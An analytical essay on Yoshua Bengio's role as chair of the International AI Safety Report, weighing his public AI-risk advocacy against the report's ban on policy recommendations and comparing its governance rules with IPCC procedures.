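# How Yoshua Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report while campaigning on AI risk

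## The report, its chair and the idea of a policy entrepreneur

The International AI Safety Report surveys the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that can do many different tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what harm could come from them and the methods for reducing it. About thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations started the work in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it since. An interim report came out in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris, and the second on 3 February 2026, ahead of one in New Delhi.

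The report's model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that sums up climate science for governments. Bengio wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post that shares its title with the interim report, that the text makes no policy recommendations, "as requested".

Bengio, the report's chair, had been making policy recommendations all year. In the eight months before the summit he signed a call to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems, signed a statement that listed AI alongside nuclear war as a danger, and asked a US Senate subcommittee for licences, bans and an international treaty. He continued after the summit, and in September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that its members faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

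Bengio has strong public views about what governments should do, but he chairs a report that is not allowed to tell them what to do. He may have seen an opening and skilfully used the chair to persuade governments, or he may be a scientist with two jobs who mostly kept them apart. Political scientists would call the first kind of person a "policy entrepreneur", but the term, used loosely, could fit almost any busy person with opinions.

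### Windows and entrepreneurs

The American political scientist John Kingdon popularised the term. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* examined why governments take up some problems and not others. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises the three streams Kingdon described, which run through a political system at the same time and largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix, often after a disaster. In the policy stream, analysts and experts develop proposals. In the politics stream, elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood change what politicians are willing to do. A policy window is a short period in which the three streams meet, so that an acknowledged problem, a workable proposal and the will to act are all present.

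Policy windows depend on more than attention to a problem. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2013) stresses that attention can swing suddenly to a new problem, but policy may change dramatically only if policymakers are both willing and able to solve it. Signé cites work by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, who found that whether a disaster opens a window depends largely on the setting, including whether organised groups are ready to use the event.

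A policy entrepreneur is a person who spends time, energy, reputation or money to move an idea onto the government's agenda, in the hope of a later return. Suppose an engineer has spent ten years drafting a law on dam inspections that no minister wants. A dam fails when an election is near, and within the week she is in the minister's office with the draft. She had a solution ready and connected it to the problem while people were listening, though she caused neither the failure nor the election. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024) mentions a real case from the covid-19 pandemic, which forced health bureaucracies to coordinate more closely. Entrepreneurs used that coordination to introduce new kinds of treatment for people with drug addiction.

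Kingdon describes policy entrepreneurs as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas", and by the second half of that phrase anyone who works to get AI risk taken seriously would count. Petridou and colleagues also require an entrepreneur to find an unmet need, choose a solution for it, take on the risk of promoting that solution, and build a team to see it through. The difference matters for a chair who is not allowed to propose solutions. Knaggård (2015), in *The Multiple Streams Framework and the problem broker*, calls people who do only the first part of this work problem brokers. They present a condition as a public problem and work to get policymakers to accept that view, whether or not they have a policy to suggest.

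### Advocates and brokers

Roger Pielke, another American political scientist, wrote *The Honest Broker* about how experts should behave toward decision-makers. Its first chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics* (2012), begins with a visitor who asks a local where to have dinner. As a reviewer in American Scientist retells it, an issue advocate steers the visitor to one favourite restaurant, while an honest broker gives the visitor information on all the restaurants and lets them choose.

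Pielke explains in *Making sense of science in policy and politics* that the advocate wants to narrow the choices, often to one, while the broker wants to clarify or widen them. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay published by 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science, gives the example of the climate scientist James Hansen, who acted as an issue advocate when he argued that solving the climate crisis requires nuclear energy. Pielke's usual example of a broker is the travel website Expedia, where customers find out "what we could do, not what we should do".

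Pielke also describes the science arbiter and the stealth issue advocate. A science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions, much as an expert committee of a national academy does. A stealth issue advocate pushes a preferred policy while claiming only to report the science. Pielke considers open advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he blames stealth advocacy for the bad reputation scientists get when they advocate.

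By these definitions, Bengio in 2023 was openly an issue advocate. The report he took on was mostly science arbitration, with some honest brokering where its writers compare ways of reducing risk. People disagree about whether one person can both advocate and do this kind of work. *Devaluing Science*, in The New Atlantis, describes the honest broker as someone who "has no stake or stated interest in the outcome", which would rule Bengio out. Pielke thinks it is very hard for any individual to arbitrate or broker on a contested issue, because everybody has biases and hardly anybody knows all that is relevant, so he would give the work to committees. His view implies judging the whole body of writers, advisers and government nominees, including whether they could hold their chair to the evidence. That seems the fairer test, though a chair who appoints the writers has more influence than the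 other members.

The two sets of terms overlap. The engineer with the dam bill is both a policy entrepreneur and an issue advocate, and she could hardly be an honest broker about her own bill. But she might campaign for a permanent panel on dam safety and then be scrupulous about what it writes. Bengio could in principle have done something similar.

### What would count as entrepreneurship by a chair

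Every synthesis involves framing, because somebody has to decide which risks to lead with, how much space to give the unlikely ones and how to word the uncertainty. One sign of policy entrepreneurship would be Bengio pushing these choices further toward alarm than the evidence required. A second would be coalition-building, in which he recruited governments, companies and scientists to a cause rather than to help draft the report. A third would be releasing findings when there is a chance to change policy, with a proposal ready for policymakers to adopt. A fourth would be creating institutions that would outlast any one edition and carry on his ideas.

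Signé also reports research by Johannesson and Qvist on entrepreneurs who use subtler methods to shape the decision process itself. They neutralise opponents by controlling who takes part, limit scrutiny of contentious points, and obtain commitments in small steps before anyone sees the full extent of the change. These methods work best where the arrangements are temporary, the process is unusual, or the entrepreneur has a large say in its design. The International AI Safety Report fits these conditions fairly closely, because it was new and its chair picked the writers.

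Several things could also count against calling Bengio a policy entrepreneur. Governments chose the summits at which the report would appear, so a well-timed edition proves little about him. He was just doing the chair's job if another competent chair would have produced much the same text, or if he let through wording milder than his own published views, gave room to scientists who think he is wrong, or left options open where closing them would have helped his campaign. If the record shows only framing, "problem broker" is the better term. What he wrote in his own name is evidence of his advocacy, and it bears on his role as chair only where he used the authority or access that came with the post.

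### Bengio before November 2023

Bengio had an unusually strong reputation to draw on. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that current AI is based on. He was a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. In 2022 he became the world's most cited computer scientist by h-index, which is high for researchers who have many widely cited papers.

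Bengio also had experience in AI policy. He had helped create the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, led a working group of the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, and co-chaired the Canadian government's advisory council on AI. His worries in those years were discrimination, autonomous weapons and the concentration of power.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he posted later in 2023, Bengio dates his change of mind to the winter and spring of that year. He had earlier read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about losing control of superhuman AI, and had followed the argument without feeling that it applied to his own work. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two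 he was more impressed than reassured. Its successor, GPT-4, reasoned noticeably better, apparently without any new principle behind it. Bengio had also spent over two years on a training method that he thought might supply the reasoning ability these systems still lacked. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. In the essay, he also denies ever making the statement behind a BBC headline from that May, which said he "feels 'lost'" over his life's work.

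Bengio's first public step was to sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, which became known as the pause letter. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, listed him first among the prominent signatories. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. It did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. Its other demands were new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

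*Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* explains why Bengio signed the letter. He wrote that he would probably not have signed one like it a year earlier, and he saw little hope of persuading the companies. He wanted to start a public debate and "put this issue on more radar screens", which is close to a textbook description of agenda-setting. He was more selective about the letter's content than its reputation suggests. He called the idea that GPT-4 would become autonomous technically wrong, worried more about what people would do with such tools, and distanced himself from "long-termism", which gives great weight to the far future.

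The second text, announced on 30 May 2023 in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), was a single sentence. In it, Bengio and several hundred others declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wrote in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* that they wanted to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks and to show how many experts took them seriously. The sentence proposed no policy, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it as well. LeCun, who worked at Meta, was not among the Turing Award winners who signed.

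Bengio was far more specific when he testified before the US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 25 July 2023, alongside Russell and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic (Hendrix, 2023, *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*). In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he named four things that governments could influence: who has access to powerful AI, how well its goals match human intentions, how capable it is, and how far it can act in the world. He asked governments to pass binding national and multilateral rules that go beyond voluntary guidelines, greatly expand research on AI safety and governance, and fund work on defences against rogue AI in secure laboratories under multilateral oversight.

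His detailed proposals went further than either of the texts he had signed. He wanted independent audits, licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, and registration of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He also wanted criminal law to restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities. For very advanced systems that might develop goals of their own, he proposed strict regulation or a ban until there was clear evidence of safety. He called for an international treaty and a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. He conceded that the most extreme risks were very uncertain and said he leaned toward prudence. He praised the British government's new AI task force as a good example of how to begin, and a little over three months later that government made him chair.

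In October 2023 Bengio was the first author of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, written with Hinton and others. The people who appointed him chair of the report already knew his views on AI risk.

Bengio's essay on changing his mind also comes closest to giving a rule for holding both roles. He argues that caution means different things in inquiry and in decision-making, and gives the example of two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare. Bengio thinks scientists should "avoid making claims we can't support", while decision-makers should take precautions before the evidence is complete. He also warned AI researchers against presenting themselves as staunch advocates of a single view, not long after he had asked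 the Senate for a treaty. The rule is sound for two people with different jobs, but it is harder to apply when Bengio addresses the same ministers in both roles, sometimes in the same month, and they have to work out which kind of caution he means.

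## The appointment at Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, closed the summit on 2 November 2023 with a speech announcing that Bengio had agreed to chair "the production of the inaugural report". In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he also said that every country had committed to nominate experts. His government set out the terms the same day in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement of six short paragraphs followed by a list of countries. It is subtitled "Statement by the Chair", which refers to the United Kingdom as host of the summit, not to Bengio.

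### The terms of the commission

The UK government's statement opens with the countries' agreement to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, the summit's name for the most advanced general-purpose models. In the Bletchley Declaration the day before, governments had pledged to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, and the report was a way to do that.

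As host of the AI Safety Summit, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. A group of leading AI academics would support him, and an Expert Advisory Panel, with representatives from the countries at the summit and "other partner countries", would give advice. British officials described the number of academics only as "appropriate" and did not specify who would choose them.

The report's "narrowly defined scope" was to review the latest research on the risks and capabilities of frontier models. A simple program that sorts job applications and discriminates against women would fall outside it, however well researchers had documented the harm. The emphasis on the most powerful systems, which critics of the summit disliked, was therefore part of the commission before Bengio had recruited any writers. He was not responsible for it as chair, though he had been advising the British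 government on frontier AI since September.

Bengio was to summarise existing research and identify priorities for further research, "rather than producing new material", so he could not order an experiment to settle a dispute. Where researchers had published little, as on loss of control, the writers could only describe the gap and the disagreement around it.

The statement also rules out policy or regulatory recommendations. It gives no reason, but the restriction suited the host government. A week earlier, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak had promised not to "rush to regulate" and had asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. A government with that view had more use for a survey of the evidence than for a list of new laws. Bengio agreed with Sunak that the risks were serious, but in July he had asked the US Senate for licences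 and a treaty, which went well beyond what Sunak's government wanted. The restriction kept such proposals out of the report.

Britain undertook to "stand up the Secretariat", so one government both picked the chair and supplied his staff. The report had to appear before the next summit, which South Korea had agreed to co-host within six months. Sunak's word "inaugural" and the stated aim of sustaining a shared understanding as capabilities increase both suggest later editions, but the statement contains no commitment to a second report.

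### What the countries agreed to

The statement ends with a list of 29 countries and the European Union. The list includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Ukraine, but not Russia or the United Nations, although Sunak said that the UN Secretary-General supported the idea.

Only one of these governments, the UK's, chose Bengio. It blurred this in its press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, by telling journalists that countries had agreed he would lead the work. Its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is more careful, describing the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as commissioning Bengio and all the countries present as having "welcomed the UK's initiative". Ministers gave Parliament much the same account a week later in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

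In Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, Bengio said he was "honoured to have been appointed by the UK Government". When the interim report came out, Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, said she had commissioned him. Her remarks in DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* begin "When I commissioned Professor Bengio".

The chair's summary describes the countries as agreeing to a report "led by" Bengio, so their delegates presumably knew his name and did not object, which is weaker than choosing him. In his 2024 post about the interim report, Bengio wrote of "an international mandate" that followed from "a resolution taken by 30 countries". That is a fair description of the report's mandate but a generous one of his own. If thirty governments had elected him, they would have knowingly endorsed a chair with strong public views, but one government chose him and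 the others went along with it.

China's part is unclear, because the agreement was made on the second day and accounts differ on whether China was there. Kinnard (2023), in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, reported for the Associated Press that it was not. On the Friday, China's science ministry said that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended the ministerial meeting. According to The Japan Times (2023), Britain had left China off its list of "like-minded" participants and Wu was missing from the official photograph. Britain still included China among the countries that had agreed to support the report.

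### A climate panel for AI

The idea was older than the summit, and Bengio had a part in it. In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four kinds of international body that governments might create. Bengio was one of its eleven authors, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One proposed body was a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body that would establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and ways to manage them. The authors compared it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but expected it to struggle because scientists had done so little research on advanced AI and because it would have to resist attempts to politicise its work. They gave the job of setting safety standards, and possibly of checking that countries complied, to a separate organisation. Bengio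 had thus co-written a paper that separated scientific assessment from rule-making some months before he had to keep the two apart himself.

In October the idea gained more prominent backers. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). They argued that politicians lacked a basic understanding of what they were being asked to regulate. They thought a panel that did no research of its own and proposed no policies would avoid the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, then called for a similar body, as International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported.

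Sunak took up the idea on 26 October. He said he would propose a "truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, to publish a report on the state of AI science. The next day Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a list of design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Schmidt was again a co-author, as was Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

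The commission of 2 November kept most of the scope of these proposals but very little of the institution they described. Suleyman and colleagues wanted a body that would concentrate on safety and security, rely on experts and stay out of policymaking, and Bengio's terms matched all three points. But they also wanted regular evaluations and "a stable funding base that allows for complete analytic independence", whereas Bengio had about six months to produce one report, with a staff from the British government. They wanted the panel to develop internationally recognised benchmarks for measuring AI, and Suleyman hoped that companies would report to it on what they had built, but Bengio had only existing research to work with.

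Sunak's own plan changed too. Under the 26 October version, a panel nominated by countries would publish the report. In the statement a week later, the panel would only advise, and the chair would produce the report with a group of academics. This made the choice of chair much more important.

In Kingdon's terms, Bengio had helped to prepare a solution before the policy window opened, as had several current and former heads of large companies. Sunak credited only the climate panel. Neither Bengio nor ministers seem to have said publicly that he pressed them to adopt the idea or put himself forward to lead it. His co-authorship makes him one of the idea's early supporters, but there is no evidence that he was the policy entrepreneur who got it adopted.

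### Why the government chose Bengio

Bengio was already advising the British government eight weeks before his appointment was announced at the summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a progress report of 7 September, listed him first of seven people on the taskforce's new advisory board. The taskforce, part of the science department that would later appoint him, recruited researchers to test powerful models for dangerous abilities. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was also on the board. The board's vice chair, Matt Clifford, was helping to prepare the summit as one of the prime minister's representatives. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which later hosted the Secretariat of the International AI Safety Report.

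The UK government promised that all taskforce appointments would comply with the department's policy on conflicts of interest. At the time, nobody seems to have publicly raised the separate question of whether an adviser to the department could also chair an independent report for it.

The UK government gave its only official reasons for choosing Bengio in the press release. It called him the most-cited computer scientist in the world, the founder of Mila and an adviser to both Britain and the UN, and said he was "uniquely placed to lead this work". It presented his ties to the government as a qualification but did not mention his opinions about AI risk, which ministers almost certainly knew. In his speech of 26 October, Sunak had read out the statement on extinction that Bengio signed in May, adding that some experts thought extinction would never happen.

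There seems to be no public account of how ministers chose Bengio. The statement, the press release, the chair's summary and the update to Parliament give no selection criteria or shortlist and mention no other candidate, so it is unknown whether the government considered anyone else. Only a week passed between Sunak's proposal and the announcement, which left little time for an open competition. Bengio may well have been approached earlier. Knowing when, and by whom, would help to show whether he sought the job or merely accepted it.

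### The case for and against him

Few people could have questioned Bengio's credentials. Besides the Turing Award and the citations, his Mila profile lists fellowships of the Royal Societies of London and Canada and a seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which he joined in 2023. His university job also mattered, because company heads were meeting ministers at the summit and the best-known calls for a scientific panel over the previous month had come from people in the industry. Suleyman and Schmidt had wanted researchers in charge "rather than political appointees or diplomats", and Bengio was a researcher, though a government had appointed him.

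Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, welcomed the choice as an example of Canadian leadership on AI governance, according to *Montreal's Bengio to lead international effort to study frontier AI* (Hemmadi, 2023). But Bengio co-chaired Champagne's advisory council, so the minister's enthusiasm is weak evidence of what less friendly governments thought. China accepted a report with Bengio at its head. A Montreal professor was probably easier for Beijing to accept than someone from an American laboratory, but this is a guess, since no Chinese official seems to have commented on him.

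The case against appointing Bengio to lead a summary of the science was that he had taken a side on the main question in dispute. According to the UK government, participants at the summit had "a range of views" about which risks should come first. Bengio's view was well known. In the weeks before the summit, he, Hinton and others published their paper on managing extreme risks, which VentureBeat covered under a headline about large technology companies spending a third of their AI budgets on the problem. The same article reported LeCun's reply that current risks did not call for such urgent measures.

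A neutral chair of the same rank would have been hard to find. All three winners of the 2018 Turing Award had taken public positions on AI risk by November 2023, and one of them, Yann LeCun, worked for a company whose models the report would cover. A less famous chair might have had no declared position, but might also have had more trouble persuading senior scientists to help or governments to read the report.

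Bengio did not adopt a more neutral tone for the announcement. His quotation in the press release complains of "not nearly enough investment into protecting the public". The sentence was evidently reused, since UKTN (2023) had printed it word for word in September, when he joined the taskforce's board. Bengio was judging how much governments and companies ought to spend, although the report he chaired was not to make such judgements.

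### Critics and the press

Critics of the summit mostly had other targets. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, objected to any AI panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whoever chaired it. It repeated complaints that the IPCC's reports are too pessimistic and play down uncertainty, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can fill the author teams with people who share their ideology. It also suggested that an AI panel might one day approve models before they reached the market, a power the British statement did not confer. The complaint about author teams was more relevant, since a chair who picks his own writers could also choose people who share his views.

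Other critics thought the companies had too much influence. In *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, Perrigo (2023) quotes Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, describing "a complete industry capture of this conversation". She said the summit had at first seemed almost entirely about distant harms, and she welcomed a late shift toward nearer ones. Vidushi Marda, a delegate based in Bangalore, asked why most of the civil society groups in the room were British or American. An academic chair and a panel with members from Kenya, Brazil and India partly addressed these objections, but the restriction to frontier AI did not.

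The criticism closest to Bengio himself was about his message. In *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute, will deliver landmark report* (2023), Hemmadi noted that some AI scholars saw warnings like his and Hinton's as a distraction from bias, discrimination and job losses. Bengio answered at an event in London on 3 November that governments should deal with both sets of problems. No critic seems to have objected to the appointment itself in print at the time.

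One reason may be that few people noticed the appointment. Kinnard called the summit's achievements "arguably modest" and gave Bengio a single sentence. Perrigo focused on AI companies' promise to let governments test their models early, and found it short on detail. The Canadian business site The Logic paid more attention, publishing two articles in two days.

Hemmadi interviewed Bengio in London the day after the announcement. Bengio expected to consult specialists in ethics, national security, biosafety, chemical weapons and the social sciences as well as AI. He worried that governments and companies would try to weaken his findings, as they had reportedly done with the climate panel's, but thought the tight deadline might give them less chance to do so. In the same interview, he called for a licensing system that would require companies to prove to independent scientists that their models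 were safe. "If you don't behave properly", he said, "then we take out your licence."

The article mentions that the report would make no recommendations, but it begins by describing the report as a way to help policymakers "better appreciate what he believes are the potentially catastrophic risks" of AI. The British government had commissioned a summary of what researchers had found, not what Bengio believed. He may never have described the job in those terms. But he had discussed the report and the licences in the same conversation, a day after becoming chair, and a journalist had already conflated the two.

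## The rules that gave the chair the last word

Bengio had worked for three months without published rules when the British government issued them on 1 February 2024, while Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, was visiting him in Montreal. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), subtitled "principles and procedures", sets out in 33 numbered paragraphs who writes the report, who advises and who settles disputes. Officials said in a press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, that they had drawn on good practice at bodies such as the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. In the same release, Bengio promised that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing", but the rules gave them a much smaller role.

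### What the Chair decides

Under paragraph 16, the Chair has "ultimate responsibility" for a report from beginning to end. Paragraph 17 gives him the final decision on its scope, on who joins the Writing Group and on its content, "including wording in the final version". He also appoints the senior advisers, who guide the writers. The Secretariat advises him on whom to recruit, but he can ignore the advice.

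Bengio chairs the Expert Advisory Panel, which gained a United Nations nominee after Bletchley. The panel meets at least twice for each report, and its members comment on drafts but do not vote. Their membership is reviewed after every summit, but the rules provide no way to review the Chair's position, remove him or appeal his decisions. An unhappy government could withdraw its nominee, and Britain could presumably have withdrawn the staff, but neither could order a change to the text.

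It is not clear who drafted these rules. The UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes them as agreed by the Chair and the Panel, so Bengio had at least some part in the arrangement that gave him the last word. The quieter policy entrepreneurs rely on this kind of influence over a process. But the nominees of thirty governments apparently accepted his powers, which is more explicit consent than those governments had given to his appointment. The nominees may not have had long to bargain, because Britain announced the Panel and the rules on the same day.

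Other paragraphs limit how the Chair can use his authority. Reports must weigh evidence impartially and admit its weaknesses. They may cite work that has not been peer reviewed only if it is of high quality. Paragraph 11 keeps the original commission's ban on policy recommendations. The most important limit is paragraph 8, which requires a report to state where experts agree, acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement" and present the debate objectively. A chair who followed it could not present his own opinion on a disputed question as settled. But the rules name no one other than the Chair to judge whether he has followed it.

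### One sentence from draft to print

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), states that some experts find scenarios in which people lose control of AI implausible, others think them likely, and some consider them improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one government's nominee had objected to the word "likely" and wanted the report to state that most experts reject the idea. The rules show how that objection would have been handled.

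Bengio would already have decided, after hearing the Panel, that loss of control was within the report's scope. A writer he had appointed would draft the sentence from the published research. At this stage Bengio and the writers could change it, but the senior advisers could only suggest changes.

The nominee would raise his objection after seeing a draft, probably at a Panel meeting. He could not edit the text. The Secretariat would collate his comments with everyone else's and coordinate any edits, and under paragraph 31 Bengio and the Secretariat would have to look for wording that the whole Panel could accept. They might offer to add, as the interim report does, that experts broadly agree today's systems pose no significant risk of this kind. Or they might ask for his evidence. Bengio would find it hard to refuse a good survey showing that most experts reject the idea, because paragraph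 8 requires him to describe the disagreement accurately. If the nominee merely disliked the word, the same paragraph would weaken his objection, since some researchers do think loss of control is likely.

If they still disagreed, Bengio would decide under paragraph 32, and he could keep the sentence even if every other nominee sided with the objector. The Panel would then receive a near-final version, and under paragraph 33 the objector could have his view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report printed two notes from Ireland's nominee at the back. The rules do not specify who writes such a note, how long it can be or whether the Chair may answer it. They also include no stage at which ministers approve the text, although the British government owns the copyright.

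A writer who disagreed with Bengio would have less recourse than the nominee. Under paragraph 33, only Panel members can have a note, while writers and senior advisers share credit by name for the whole report. Bengio did recruit people who disagree with him, but if he overruled one of them, the rules would not require any published record of it.

This is hard to square with a sentence in the interim report, repeated in the 2025 report, that the independent experts writing it, led by the Chair, "collectively had full discretion over its content". If the Chair had the final decision on wording, the group did not have full discretion in the ordinary sense. The sentence makes more sense as a claim that outsiders did not control the content. In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio wrote that it had been important to him that the British government agreed to the scientists' "complete independence".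 The UK government later went further, saying that there had been no industry or government influence over the content. That is too strong if it includes the governments' nominees, who had some influence, though no control. Bengio thanked them for helping to shape the report's scope and for comments that had "broadened and strengthened" it.

### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

Governments have much more control at the IPCC. They approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, in session with the scientists who wrote the underlying report, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024). They "accept" the full chapters without line-by-line discussion, and the lead authors remain responsible for them. The scientists can veto any change to the summary that misrepresents the science, according to Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. In such a session,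 the nominee who disliked "likely" could have held up the sentence until the governments and scientists all agreed on the wording. In February 2022, they spent two intense weeks going through a 35-page summary this way, according to Bomzan (2022), in *IPCC*, a news report for the Third World Network.

Bengio did not have time to work that way. The IPCC's procedures (2013) normally give experts eight weeks to review a first draft, and governments and experts at least eight more to review a second. Those two rounds would have taken more than half the time between the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and governments would still have had to argue over the text line by line.

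Bengio's rules also made it easier to be candid about unlikely disasters. Bommasani, one of the report's writers, mentions an old criticism that IPCC reports may leave out or play down extreme possibilities because the panel's members agree most readily on numerical estimates of expected outcomes. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. If thirty governments had needed to approve a sentence on loss of control, it might well have been vaguer or left out. Scientists who think the risk is imaginary would not have considered that a loss.

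The drawback was that governments were not committed to the result. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC's sessions, describes how ministers repeat sentences from the summaries in their speeches, and how those sentences go on to shape negotiations and policymaking. Governments therefore fight over the wording and can hardly disown it afterwards. The IPCC regards their endorsement as part of what gives a report its authority. By contrast, a minister who dislikes a finding in Bengio's report can truthfully reply that her country only gave advice. The best substitute for endorsement was a task given to the Panel's members, who are to "share and promote the findings" at home, according to the list of members in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. That gave Bengio a potential advocate for the report in each country.

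The IPCC's chair has far less authority than Bengio. The IPCC chair leads the team that writes the synthesis report, which draws together the panel's other work, but can only nominate the team's members, and an elected committee called the Bureau has to approve them. Governments then adopt the report's long version section by section and approve its summary line by line.

The two bodies treat dissent differently as well. The climate panel, the IPCC, requires lead authors to record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus, according to slides by its chair, Jim Skea, published by ENSSER (2025), a European network of scientists. The IPCC keeps other kinds of disagreement out of the science, so a government's objection on policy or procedure goes into the minutes of the session. Bengio's rules cover scientific disputes in paragraph 8, but paragraph 33 has no test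 of validity, so a nominee can have a complaint about tone noted as readily as a point about evidence.

After a report is final, the IPCC also publishes its formal review drafts, the comments on them and the authors' responses. The British rules call for an open process but do not require publishing these documents. Drafts and comments would show how often Bengio overruled people and in which direction. Without them, outsiders have to judge his conduct from the published text, the few noted dissents and what participants choose to say.

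### Whose views the text represents

The interim report states categorically that it "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any particular writer or adviser, or of the governments that supported it. Two sentences later, it adds that the Chair has ultimate responsibility for the report. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, repeats the disclaimer unchanged. In the 2026 report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) changed the wording to "does not necessarily represent".

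Nobody seems to have explained the change publicly, and the new version is more accurate. Bengio must have agreed with much of what he approved in 2024, including uncontroversial findings such as that AI models can reproduce biases in their training data. Read literally, the earlier disclaimer implied that even these were not his views. But institutions routinely attach such disclaimers to reports, and one added adverb is weak evidence that Bengio had come to think of the text as his own.

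A person can have final authority over a text that does not express their own view. A judge can apply a law she would have voted against, because the law exists apart from her opinion and other people can check her reading of it. The published research constrained Bengio in the same way. Anyone could check it to see whether experts disagreed about loss of control, so a chair who denied the disagreement would soon have been caught.

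The research gave him less help in deciding how much weight each side deserved. The interim report's sentence refers to "some" experts and "others" without counting them, and the report acknowledges that there was no agreed method for assessing the likelihood. Choosing between "some" and "many" was therefore a matter of judgement, and Bengio had the last word on it, on the subject where he held his strongest public views. A disclaimer can't show readers whether he leaned to one side, or which. The reports did let him give a personal assessment separately, in a Chair's note under his own name.

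The rules were meant to be temporary, covering only the interim report and the full report that followed, and paragraph 14 called for a review before any further edition. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the review. The UK government's web page for the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), records a new list of Panel members in July 2025 but no new rules. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe the Panel as giving "technical feedback only" and the writers and the Chair as adopting reviewers' comments "where appropriate". They do not explain who decides when the writers and the Chair disagree. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 report has a section for differing views like the one in the interim report, which could mean that the nominees were satisfied or that nobody took up the offer.

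### Interests and outside campaigning

Paragraph 7 calls for transparency about "the interests of those contributing to outputs", and that must include the Chair. It does not define an interest, set up a register or require anyone to step aside from a subject. Bommasani notes that the IPCC has a detailed policy under which experts declare conflicts of interest at the outset.

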